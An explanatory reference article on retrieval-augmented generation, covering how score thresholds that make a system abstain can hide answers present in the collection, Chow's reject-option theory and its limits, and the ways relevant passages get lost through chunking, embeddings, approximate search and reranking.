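# Silent omissions in AI systems that abstain when retrieval finds too little

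## What is a retrieval gate, and what counts as a silent omission?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine fetches documents for each question and a language model writes its answer from them, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, describes these two steps as the retrieval phase and the generation phase. Organisations use RAG for material that a public model has never seen, such as contracts, case files or internal manuals.

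Many RAG systems decline to answer when the search turns up too little. They use a retrieval gate, a rule that withholds documents, or a whole answer, when a score for the retrieved evidence falls below a threshold. The gate keeps poor evidence away from the model because poor evidence can do more harm than none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66.1% when it had documents that did not settle the question.

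A low score can have more than one explanation. The collection may hold nothing that answers the question, which is a true absence. Or it may hold the right document, but the search missed it or scored it too low to pass. The user sees "nothing found" in either case, and may well conclude that the collection has no answer.

### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's document system how long to keep expense receipts, and one sentence in a forty-page finance manual has the answer.

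Software prepares the documents before she types anything. It first cuts them into chunks, because the models that process them can take in only a limited length of text. Raby (2026), in *Document filtering by relevancy score in IBM Content Assistant*, puts the typical limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around 2,000 characters of English. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The software stores these vectors in an index.

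The same embedding model also converts the question into a vector, and the index returns the chunks whose vectors lie nearest, each with a similarity score. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65%, even though it shares no keywords with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, although a search on keywords alone would have put it first. Many systems run both vector and keyword searches and merge the results.

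The system then sorts the chunks by score and often passes them to a reranker, a second model that judges each chunk against the question again. It keeps the best *k* chunks, where *k* is a fixed number (OpenAI's default is ten), and drops the rest. *RAGSmith* (2025) distinguishes this top-*k* filter, which limits how many chunks go forward, from a similarity threshold, which sets a minimum score but doesn't limit the number of chunks. A top-*k* filter alone is not a gate, because it always returns something. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that the search tool returns its top passages even when nothing in the index answers the question, so "a miss looks exactly like a hit".

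The gate removes that uniformity. Whatever passes it goes into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer. If too little passes, the system abstains, which means it gives an explicit non-answer such as "I don't know" or "nothing found". The order of the steps varies by product. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a service now approaching retirement, applies the threshold before the reranker and the top-*k* cut after it, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)*. The sentence about receipts has to pass every step, whatever the order.

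### Where the gate sits

A document-level gate checks each passage separately and drops any that score below a threshold. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search for information, gives an example. A query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12, a sports car, retrieves three passages, with scores of 0.697, 0.628 and 0.600. At a threshold of 0.60, all three pass. At 0.65, only the highest-scoring passage does, and it is directly about acceleration. At 0.70, none pass, although the query and collection are the same.

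Nobody can read the right threshold off the scores. Raby writes that the raw similarity score means nothing in itself, because its range depends on the search algorithm and on the way of measuring distance, and that there is no mathematically "correct" cutoff. IBM therefore gives administrators a strictness level from 0 to 1 and computes the cutoff as

minimum + level × (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum and maximum come from IBM's own experiments. With made-up bounds of 0.4 and 0.8, the default level of 0.5 would give a cutoff of 0.6. People who use the standard interface cannot change the level. Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* describes a similar filter with coarse settings from "lowest" to "high", and advises developers to try several on their own data. OpenAI warns that a higher threshold "may exclude some potentially useful" results. How strict to be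 is at bottom a question of costs, which Chow's rule, a classic result on when a classifier should decline to decide, weighs against each other.

A question-level gate withholds the whole answer, and it can be a rule. Google Cloud's *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)* lists the reasons Google's search service skips an answer, including the lack of any high-relevance result and the lack of relevant content in the results. Neither reason shows whether the collection lacks an answer or the search missed it. Google Cloud's *AnswerGenerationSpec* lets a developer tell the service to use all results regardless of relevance. If the developer leaves the setting alone, the choice is automatic, so an organisation can run a gate without having chosen a threshold.

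The question-level gate may also be just an instruction. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) gives a typical one, which tells the model to "Use ONLY the information in CONTEXT" and otherwise respond "I don't know." The model then judges the passages itself, without a score or a set threshold. This makes the gate loose, and Microsoft concedes that its setting for restricting answers to the customer's data "isn't a hard switch". Nunepalli's system can also refuse based on the question alone, before any search. That is abstention but not a retrieval gate, because there is no retrieved evidence to score.

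In practice, the document-level gate often becomes a question-level one. Chandradevan and colleagues test a filter that drops each passage a language model rejects, and the tool refuses if none remain. IBM's product does the same using scores. Other rules apply to the retrieved list as a whole. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, discusses one based on how far the best chunk stands above the rest, and another that abstains unless at least one chunk in the bundle is relevant.

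### What a gate does to recall and precision

In information retrieval, recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system finds, and precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. The textbook section *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* treats the top *k* documents in a ranked list as the returned set.

Suppose a collection holds eight chunks relevant to a question. The top-*k* cut leaves ten chunks, six of them relevant, so recall is 6/8, or 75%, and precision is 6/10, or 60%. A document-level gate then removes five of the ten, including two relevant ones. Four of the remaining five are relevant, so precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 50%. A gate only removes chunks, so it can never raise recall. The loss in recall is also harder to notice than the gain in precision. A reader can calculate precision by reading the five remaining chunks, but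 calculating recall requires knowing that the collection holds eight relevant chunks, four of which the reader can't see.

Low recall does not always matter. If the employee's question needs one sentence and that sentence is among the four relevant chunks, the system can answer without the others. A single question needs only sufficient context, which Rashtchian and Juan define as retrieved text with all the information needed for a definitive answer. Their example is a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while a passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

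### Six outcomes

For each question, the evidence can be in one of three states, and in each state the system can answer or abstain. "Retrieved" here means that the search returned enough evidence to answer, regardless of what a gate did with it afterwards.

| State of the evidence | The system answers | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Normally a correct answer, though the gate or the model may still lose a fact or get one wrong | False abstention, and a silent omission |
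| In the collection, but missed in whole or in part | A false answer, a correct one from the model's memory, or a correct one that lacks a material fact (a silent omission) | False abstention, and a silent omission |
| Absent from the collection | An answer without support, even if it happens to be true | Correct abstention on a true absence |

A silent omission is relevant material that is in the collection but missing from the output, with nothing in the output to show that it is missing. A false abstention occurs when the system abstains on a question the collection can answer.

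For some purposes, researchers merge the two lower rows. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models on three yes-or-no variables: whether the retrieved text contained everything the answer needed, whether the model abstained, and whether its answer was correct. It defines good behavior as answering correctly after a successful retrieval or abstaining after a failed one. This is a fair test of the language model, which should abstain when it lacks the text it needs. But "failed retrieval" covers both a miss and a true absence, and these are very different situations for the user.

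Their own results bring out how different. They assembled the collection from the documents relevant to their test questions, so a failed retrieval in their experiments is a miss and not a true absence. With keyword search on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, retrieval failed for about 76% of questions, and the model Qwen3.5 9B abstained on 55% of those. Multiply the two, and on roughly 42% of all questions the model did the right thing while the user went without an answer that was in the collection. (When the same model answered without the evidence it needed, it was right 29% of the time, which is why the table has a place for correct answers from memory.)

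Other experiments control whether the index contains the evidence. Chandradevan and colleagues run each question twice, once on the full index and once with the answering passages deleted. They call the resulting true absence an "index hole". *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) also deletes the supporting passages, and explicitly distinguishes missing evidence from "merely incomplete retrieval". In a working system, where no one has deleted passages as a test, the operator does not know which of the two caused an abstention.

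### Two ways to leave something out

In the simpler form of silent omission, the system reports that it found nothing when the question was answerable. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, from a system they built to resemble those in industry. Asked what platform the firm Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019, the system replied that this "is not specified". A sentence in the source document says it was an online booking platform, but the retrieved chunk began just after that sentence. There are various other causes, and these omissions can occur even when retrieval finds the answer. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions whose answer was in the retrieved text. The language-model filter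 of Chandradevan and colleagues led the search tool to refuse 28% of answerable questions in one test set and 36% in another.

The other form is a correct answer that lacks a material fact, one that would change what the reader concludes or does. Leung and colleagues asked their system what sentences a court had given to two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. It correctly replied that Cooper got four years, but left out Nelson's three. A careful reader would catch this omission because the question names both people. An omission is harder to catch when nothing in the reply suggests a gap, as when they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The system cited the country's location, climate and topography, but left out that it faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form.

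An omission is not silent if the answer mentions that the information is missing, although the answer can still mislead. The same system was asked which of two other defendants had the longer sentence. It named G. Torres, with four years, and added that the provided context did not mention H. Price's sentence. Price's sentence was eight years, and the search had found the chunk containing this information, but the reranker's threshold had excluded it.

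An abstention is at least visible, even though the miss behind it is not, and a user who knows she has no answer can rephrase the question, ask a colleague or open the manual. How likely she is to do so may depend on the wording. Microsoft's message is that the information "isn't present in the retrieved documents", with a suggestion to try another query. This is true even after a miss, and Microsoft lists the message as a common problem when the information does exist. IBM's message is that "there is no relevant document available", which is false after a miss, though a user who has selected a single document can run the question again without that filter. An incomplete answer comes with no suggestion to try again, so the user has little reason to keep looking.

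### A thousand questions a day

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions a day, answers 700 and abstains on 300. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. On one day, 285 of the abstentions are true absences, so 15 people miss an answer that the collection holds. On another day, only 150 are true absences, so 150 people miss one. If the collection can answer all 700 questions that the system answered, the system abstained on about 2% of the answerable questions on the first day (15 of 715) and about 18% on the second (150 of 850). The operator's log shows 700 answers and 300 abstentions on both days.

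The 700 answers raise a smaller version of the same problem. A reviewer can find the false ones by checking each against its citations, but the citations show only what the system used, so an answer like the one about Cooper passes. For the 300 unanswered questions, there is no text to review. To learn how many had answers in the collection, somebody has to search it by some other means for at least a sample of them.

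## When is it right to abstain, and what does that theory assume?

Engineers worked out when a machine should decline to answer long before language models existed. In 1957, C. K. Chow asked when a character-reading machine should leave a character unread instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. A large literature on the "reject option" has grown from that rule, and it is the natural place to look for advice on how strict a retrieval gate should be.

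### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. If the machine answers, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

If the machine rejects, the loss is c, whatever the truth. If it answers, the expected loss is 1 − p, where p is its probability of being right. So it should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. At p = 1 − c, the two choices have the same expected loss.

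Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. They point out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is above the threshold. A guess with a 96% chance of being right is treated the same as one with an 88% chance.

Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated Chow's result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* and noted that only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a false answer about how long to keep receipts would cost the employee a €50 claim, and asking the finance department would cost €5 of working time, the ratio c is 0.1 and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

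For a yes-or-no question, abstaining makes sense only if c is below 0.5. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri explain in *Learning with Rejection* that a random guess is wrong half the time, so abstaining when c is above 0.5 is worse than guessing. If c is 0, the machine should always abstain. The 0.5 limit doesn't apply to open questions such as the one about receipts, because a random guess at a retention period is nearly always wrong. If c were 0.7, it would be right to answer such a question with only a 30% chance of success.

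### The same rule as a scoring scheme

An examiner can produce Chow's threshold by choosing the marks. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for an error. The expected score for answering is then

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k,

which is above zero when p > k/(1 + k). With k = 1, a candidate should answer when she is more than 50% sure. With k = 4 she should be more than 80% sure, which is Chow's threshold for c = 0.2. The two agree because an abstention leaves her 1 point short of a correct answer and an error leaves her 5 points short, so abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error. In general, c = 1/(1 + k). With k = 0 she should always guess.

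Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention several exams of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose that tests of language models should work the same way and state the confidence threshold in the question. For a threshold t, the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t), so a model that should answer only when it is more than 90% confident would lose 9 points for an error. The examiner can also give points for abstaining. In a prompt from *I-CALM* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0.4 and an error scores −1. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. If "I don't know" scored nothing, the threshold would be 0.5.

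Stating a threshold does not make a model follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier attempt to train a model on this scoring, with a different target in each prompt, and found that the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. The paper traced the failure to a step in training that compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread of the group's scores. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as correct answers and errors, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect on the model as losing 1.

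After they removed the division and kept the largest penalties in check, one small model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. On a test of short factual questions answered from memory, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. Chow's rule takes p as given, so a model that overestimates its chances of being right can answer when it should abstain, even if its threshold is correct.

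### Choosing a threshold without naming a cost

Often nobody can specify c, the penalty for abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that disengages. They let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of setting c.

Their starting point is the selective classifier, a pair of functions (f, g). The first, f, gives an answer to every case. The second, g, is 1 if the system should use that answer and 0 if it should say "don't know". Coverage is the share of cases in which g is 1. Selective risk is the error rate within that share:

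selective risk = share of all cases answered wrongly ÷ coverage.

If 35 of the 700 answers in the earlier example of 1,000 questions are false, the selective risk is 3.5% ÷ 70%, or 5%. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Raising the threshold moves the system along its risk-coverage curve, which plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trace this curve for a network that labels photographs. The network got about 24% of its labels wrong when it labelled 96% of the photographs, 10% when it labelled 65%, and under 2% when it labelled 26%.

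Choosing a point on the curve requires a sample of cases with known answers, a target risk, and a small probability δ of missing that target. The procedure sorts the sample by confidence score and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the accepted cases, then computes the highest true error rate that could plausibly produce so few. It uses this bound because a sample can contain few errors by chance. With a true error rate of 0.6%, for example, 500 accepted cases would contain no errors 5% of the time. If the bound is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold to accept more cases. If the bound is above the target, it tries a higher one. Each trial halves the remaining range. Each is also allotted only a fraction of δ, so that the guarantee holds for the whole search.

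In one test, the target was an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% certainty. The network got about 6.5% of a standard set of small images wrong when it had to label them all. With the chosen threshold, it labeled 79% of a fresh set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The method suits a retrieval gate for two reasons. First, the confidence score only has to rank cases well. It need not be a probability, and raw similarity scores, as Raby warned, are not probabilities. Second, nobody has to specify c. The method mainly requires that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample, which an operator cannot assume when staff start asking about a new product or the company adds an archive.

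Setting a target for risk or coverage still implies a rejection cost, c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of setting the problem: minimise total cost, maximise coverage below a given risk, or minimise risk above a given coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts a case when its own risk of error is below some cutoff and rejects it otherwise. The implied c may be larger than a risk target suggests, because the target applies to the average risk of the accepted cases. A system with a selective risk of 5% may be accepting borderline answers with a 15% chance of being wrong, in which case it behaves as if c were 0.15.

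Franc and colleagues also note that the classifier's predictions for rejected cases can be arbitrary, because they do not count towards selective risk. In a document system, a false abstention therefore does not worsen the error rate. It lowers coverage, but only by as much as a correct abstention does when the answer is truly absent. The two days of a thousand questions described earlier, with 15 and 150 missed answers, could have the same coverage and selective risk.

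### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection by their cause. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine which answer is right because the classes overlap, the available features leave out something that matters, or the model is too simple for the pattern. More training data may not help in these cases. Novelty rejection applies when a case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a reading from a broken sensor or an input that reflects conditions that have changed since training.

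Conformal prediction separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. For each possible label, it measures how strange a new case would look with that label, compared with earlier cases, and keeps every label that doesn't make the case look too strange. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply this to problems with two labels and accept only the cases in which exactly one label remains. A rejected case is ambiguous if both labels remain and novel if neither does. They also derive the error rate for the accepted cases, without assuming any particular distribution of the data. Like the guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv, theirs covers only the predictions the system makes, not the cases it rejects.

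Ambiguity and novelty don't cover every abstention in a document system. Neither category includes a familiar question with a clear answer in a document that the search failed to return. If two versions of the finance manual give different retention periods, the difficulty is ambiguity. If an employee asks about whale migration, every passage scores low, which looks like novelty. A retrieval miss can look like novelty too, because the gate compares the question only with the passages that the search returned. A novelty rejector, by contrast, compares each case with the training data, and its designer has all of that data.

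Filtering cases before the model runs adds to the problem. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated rejector", a filter that decides whether to pass a case to the predictor. It saves computing time and works with any predictor, but it often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. A score-based gate in a RAG system has much the same position. It acts before the language model processes any passages, so it can discard a useful passage based on its score alone.

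### Where a retrieval gate departs from the theory

In the cases that motivated the theory, a rejection is followed by another attempt to get the answer. Cortes and colleagues illustrate c, the cost of a rejection, with further medical tests and with transferring a caller from an automated system to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv have human experts deal with rejected medical cases. The lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe rejection as possibly prompting an investigation by another system or a human supervisor. In each example, somebody knows that the machine has declined and takes over. c can be small because it covers only getting the answer another way, which assumes that the person who takes over does get it.

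A question-level gate only partly meets this description. The system records the abstention and the user sees it, but nobody takes over the question unless she does, and she won't if she believes the message. The €5 in the earlier example is the cost of asking finance, which she pays only if she asks. If she concludes that the company has no rule and throws the receipts away, the abstention costs her far more.

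A more basic difference is that a character on a page normally has a correct reading. When Chow's machine rejects a smudged 8, there is an answer for the clerk to find, so a single penalty for all rejections is a reasonable approximation. A document system's abstentions include both true absences, where abstaining does no harm beyond the inconvenience, and false abstentions, but Chow's rule in its simple form assigns the same penalty, c, to both.

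Document-level gates are even further from the theory, because dropping a passage is not a rejection in Chow's sense. If the "case" is a passage and the two labels are relevant and irrelevant, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 keeps the passage if it is more than 80% likely to be relevant, discards it if it is less than 20% likely, and refers it to someone otherwise. A gate has no middle zone, so it treats every passage below the cutoff as irrelevant, even the doubtful ones. It is therefore an ordinary classifier that weights its two kinds of error unequally. Charoenphakdee and colleagues state the optimal rule for such a classifier. If a false positive has weight α and a false negative 1 − α, it should predict "relevant" only when the probability is above α. If similarity scores were probabilities, a cutoff of 0.6 would be right only if letting in an irrelevant passage did 1.5 times as much harm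 as losing a relevant one. That may be true for some uses, given how badly poor evidence can affect a model. But an administrator who moves a strictness slider makes this judgement without seeing it, and no one reviews the doubtful passages.

Chow's rule also depends on the score p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A better estimate of p would fix that problem but not a second one. Even if a gate had the exact probability that the model would answer correctly from the retrieved passages, two questions could both come out at 20%, the first because of a true absence and the second because of a retrieval miss. If c is 0.1, Chow's rule rightly prefers abstaining to guessing on both. But the second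 user loses an answer that could have been found, and the rule can't detect this because p is the same in both cases.

### Putting a price on the missed answer

The following extension of Chow's rule is this reference's own and not a published result. Let q be the probability that the collection holds an answer which the search missed, given everything the system can observe. Let m be the extra cost to a user who goes without that answer. An error still costs 1, which already includes the harm of not getting the true answer, and a correct answer still costs nothing. Abstaining now has an expected cost of

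c + qm,

so the system should answer when 1 − p is no greater than this, or

p ≥ 1 − c − qm.

Suppose employees who wrongly believe there is no rule on receipts lose €25 on average, on top of the €5. Then c = 0.1 and m = 0.5. The threshold is Chow's 0.9 if q is zero. If q is 0.6, abstaining costs 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the threshold falls to 0.6.

Taken alone, that result is uncomfortable, because it implies that the system should answer on weaker evidence when the search has probably failed. In practice it would seldom change the decision, because a search that has missed the answer usually leaves the model with a low p. At p = 0.3 the system should still abstain, but the loss from abstaining is larger. An operator who puts that loss at 0.1 underestimates it by a factor of four, and will see little reason to look for anything better.

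Searching again may be better. Suppose that a second search finds an existing answer with probability r, that the system then answers correctly, and that it abstains if the search fails. The second search succeeds with probability qr. Each success saves both the cost of abstaining and the cost of the missed answer, so before paying for the search itself, the expected saving is

qr(c + m).

With r = 0.5, this comes to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the expected cost falls from 0.40 to 0.22. The system should search again if doing so costs less than 0.18, or €9 in the example. A second query to an index normally costs far less than that, but a search by a person may not.

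| Probability of a missed answer (q) | Cost of abstaining | Answering threshold | Most that a second search is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

All four rows use c = 0.1, m = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The second and third rows match the two days of 300 abstentions if every missed answer was a retrieval miss, since 15 out of 300 is 0.05 and 150 out of 300 is 0.5. Searching again after every abstention would be worth at most 4.5 units on the first day and 45 on the second, where one unit is the loss from one false answer.

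A second search that adds little loss also removes most of the concern about answering on weak evidence. If it adds 0.02, searching again and abstaining if that fails has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.35 for answering at once with a 65% chance of being right. The system should therefore search again first, although answering at once would be the better choice under the model if the only options were to answer or abstain.

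The value of r depends heavily on how the second search is done. Sending the same query to the same index will usually return the same passages, so r is close to zero. A differently worded query, a keyword search after a vector search, or a person who knows where the finance manuals are would give a higher r. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, an unsuccessful second search lowers the probability of a missed answer from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A third search would then be worth about 0.13 if r stayed the same, but r would probably fall, because a document that two searches have missed is likely to be hard to find.

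The model is also crude because it assigns every missed answer the same penalty, although a lawyer who misses a precedent is harmed more than an employee who misses a canteen menu. It leaves out cases where the system gives a correct answer but omits a material fact. The value of m also depends on how the user reacts. If she always checks with finance after a "nothing found", m is close to zero and Chow's original threshold is about right.

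### Once q is known

A defender of reject-option theory could accept all of this and still hold that the theory is sound, because its mathematics doesn't require rejections to be harmless or to have a constant cost. Cortes and colleagues define the cost of rejection as c(x), which may vary from case to case, and make it constant only for simplicity. If c(x) is set to c + q(x)m, where q(x) is the probability of a missed answer for question x, Chow's derivation still holds. A second search is a third action with its own expected cost, and the system picks whichever action has the lowest.

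This reply seems right. The problem with a retrieval gate is that nobody has measured q. Operators who leave q out of the rule have in effect set it to zero, which is not a neutral choice.

Estimating q is much harder than estimating p. A reviewer can check p by comparing a sample of answers with the truth, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection method depends on such a sample. To check q, she needs to know whether the collection holds answers to the questions the system left unanswered, and she cannot rely on the search that may have missed them. An operator who finds m too hard to estimate could set the gate by a minimum recall instead, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv replace c with a target risk, but would need the same missing labels for unanswered questions.

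An average q taken from a sample would help, but it wouldn't show which abstentions merit a second search. Suppose that half of all abstentions have q = 0.9 and the other half q = 0.1. The average is 0.5, so by the figures above a second search looks worth 0.15. If the search takes ten minutes of a librarian's time, valued at 0.1, it seems worthwhile for every abstention. But it is worth 0.27 for the first half and only 0.03 for the second, so the librarian should search again only for the first half. Sorting abstentions this way requires a signal that rises and falls with q from one question to the next, whereas the similarity score was designed to measure how well a passage matches a question.

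## How does a relevant document get lost, and can the gate tell?

The sentence about expense receipts can drop out of the pipeline at several points before the gate, which receives only what the search returned. The gate can estimate q, the probability that the collection holds an answer the search missed, only if the loss leaves some trace in those passages and their scores. Whether it does depends partly on how the document got lost.

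### Chunks and vocabulary

The loss can begin before anyone asks a question, when the software splits a document into chunks. Suppose the finance manual has a table headed "Retention periods", and the software cuts the text just below the heading. The next chunk then contains the line "Receipts: 7 years" with nothing to show that the line is about keeping receipts. A question about how long to keep receipts will match that chunk less well than it would have matched the whole table.

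*DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports on a system that screens for diabetes risk using clinical guidelines. Its search failed on only two test questions, and a better search algorithm would not have solved either. In one, chunking and the software that reads text from page images had left only an abbreviated fragment of the relevant passage. In the other, the guidelines did not clearly connect sleep apnoea with diabetes, so the information was closer to being truly absent.

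Even an intact chunk may use different words from the question. The employee asks how long to keep receipts, and the manual tells staff to "retain vouchers for seven years". Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this with short profiles of invented people and questions such as "Who likes apples?" In one version they replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles". The score of BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, fell by more than 89%. Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%, which suggests that vector search reduces the vocabulary problem but does not eliminate it.

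### What one vector can hold

Weller and colleagues' full test collection, LIMIT, has 50,000 profiles and 1,000 questions, each with exactly two correct profiles. With the original wording, BM25 keyword search came close to a perfect score, while the embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results.

Part of the explanation is geometric. Each passage has only one vector, made up of d numbers, but different questions call for different sets of passages. Weller and colleagues prove that if a collection of n passages is to be able to return every possible set of k passages, with a clear gap in score between the chosen passages and the rest, then

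number of possible sets of k passages ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where the gap is 2γ. The proof is short. Each set needs its own question vector, and the vectors for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points fit on a sphere in d dimensions at that spacing.

For a collection of a million passages and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for every pair of passages, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The limit therefore matters mostly to someone who wants all the documents on a subject, such as a lawyer collecting every email about a contract. It cannot explain why a system misses a single sentence about receipts. The theorem doesn't identify which sets cannot be retrieved.

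It also doesn't explain all of the failures on LIMIT. In a smaller version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Yet when Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for a perfect score. The models have at least 1,024. Training a model on similar questions barely helped. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) makes the general point that the models which turn questions into vectors can fall well short of what the geometry allows. The information itself was easy to use, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 profiles.

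A model also loses detail when it compresses a text of any length into a vector of fixed size, which *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls "lexical collapse". The paper also describes hidden documents, whose vectors lie where they cannot be the nearest neighbour of any question.

Some documents are harder to find than others whatever the question. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured this with the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They took pairs of linked topics, such as St Martin's Church and Romanesque architecture, and used one as the query and the other as the target. They mixed the target with 799 unrelated topics and checked whether it came in the top 50. With the embedding model Contriever it did so about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This is not a miss rate for real questions, since a church and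 an architectural style are more loosely linked than a question and its answer. The more useful result is that a simple model could predict from a document's vector alone, before any search, how often the search would find it. Predicted and actual rates correlated at between 0.64 and 0.78 for the eight embedding models they tested.

### Approximate search, reranking and the top-k cut

Comparing a question with every vector in a collection of millions is slow, so large systems often use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common design groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. Suppose the receipts chunk has the third-highest similarity to the question in the whole collection, but lies just inside a cluster that the search skips. The chunk never receives a score, so lowering the gate's threshold cannot recover it. Searching more clusters could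 recover it but would take longer. Engineers usually measure the "recall" of such an index as the share of the true nearest neighbours that it returns. An index can therefore have 100% recall and still miss the receipts chunk if the chunk's vector is not among the nearest.

A reranker can then push the right chunk down the list. In the diabetes system, a reranker used on its own made the ranking worse than the baseline. *DIASENTINEL* attributes this to the reranker placing long narrative passages higher, when the answer was often in a short recommendation or something like a table. The receipts row would be at a similar disadvantage.

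The top-k cut is especially harmful when an answer needs more than one passage. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and another gives his year of birth. The second passage need not mention the film, so it may rank low for a question about *Parasite*.

*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) measured how often retrieval misses a needed passage on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine two to four facts from Wikipedia. With plain vector search, the top five results lacked at least one needed passage for 62.1% of test questions. A more elaborate pipeline, which made further searches based on the first results and had a language model judge 20 candidates, reduced this to 39.5%. The improvement shows that a better search can find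 many of the passages missing from the first top five.

Retrieval can also miss an updated fact or part of a list. Some AI assistants store facts from earlier conversations and search them when the user asks something. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four such memory systems. One system, Mem0, had stored a user's count of bird species as 27 and later as 32, but retrieved only the older figure. When asked how many items of clothing the user had to pick up or return, it retrieved a memory of a blazer at the dry cleaner's but missed two about a pair of boots, so it counted one item. The researchers attribute such failures partly to the limit of ten retrieved memories and, in another system, EverMemOS, to a reranker that placed the right memories outside the top ten.

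A language model compiled these examples from automated diagnoses, which are fallible. On failures that human annotators had also diagnosed, the method named the right type of error for 70% of Mem0's cases and 54% overall, using GPT-5.4. The individual stories are therefore less certain than the general finding, which also rests on the human annotations, that retrieval failures were frequent in all three systems that search their memories. (The fourth keeps the whole conversation in view and does no search.)

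*MemFail* (2026) describes a case where a system lost a single condition. The system had been told that Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, it retrieved two memories about her postcards. One read that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and neither included the hometown. The system answered "Maybe", although its memory store held enough information for a definite no.

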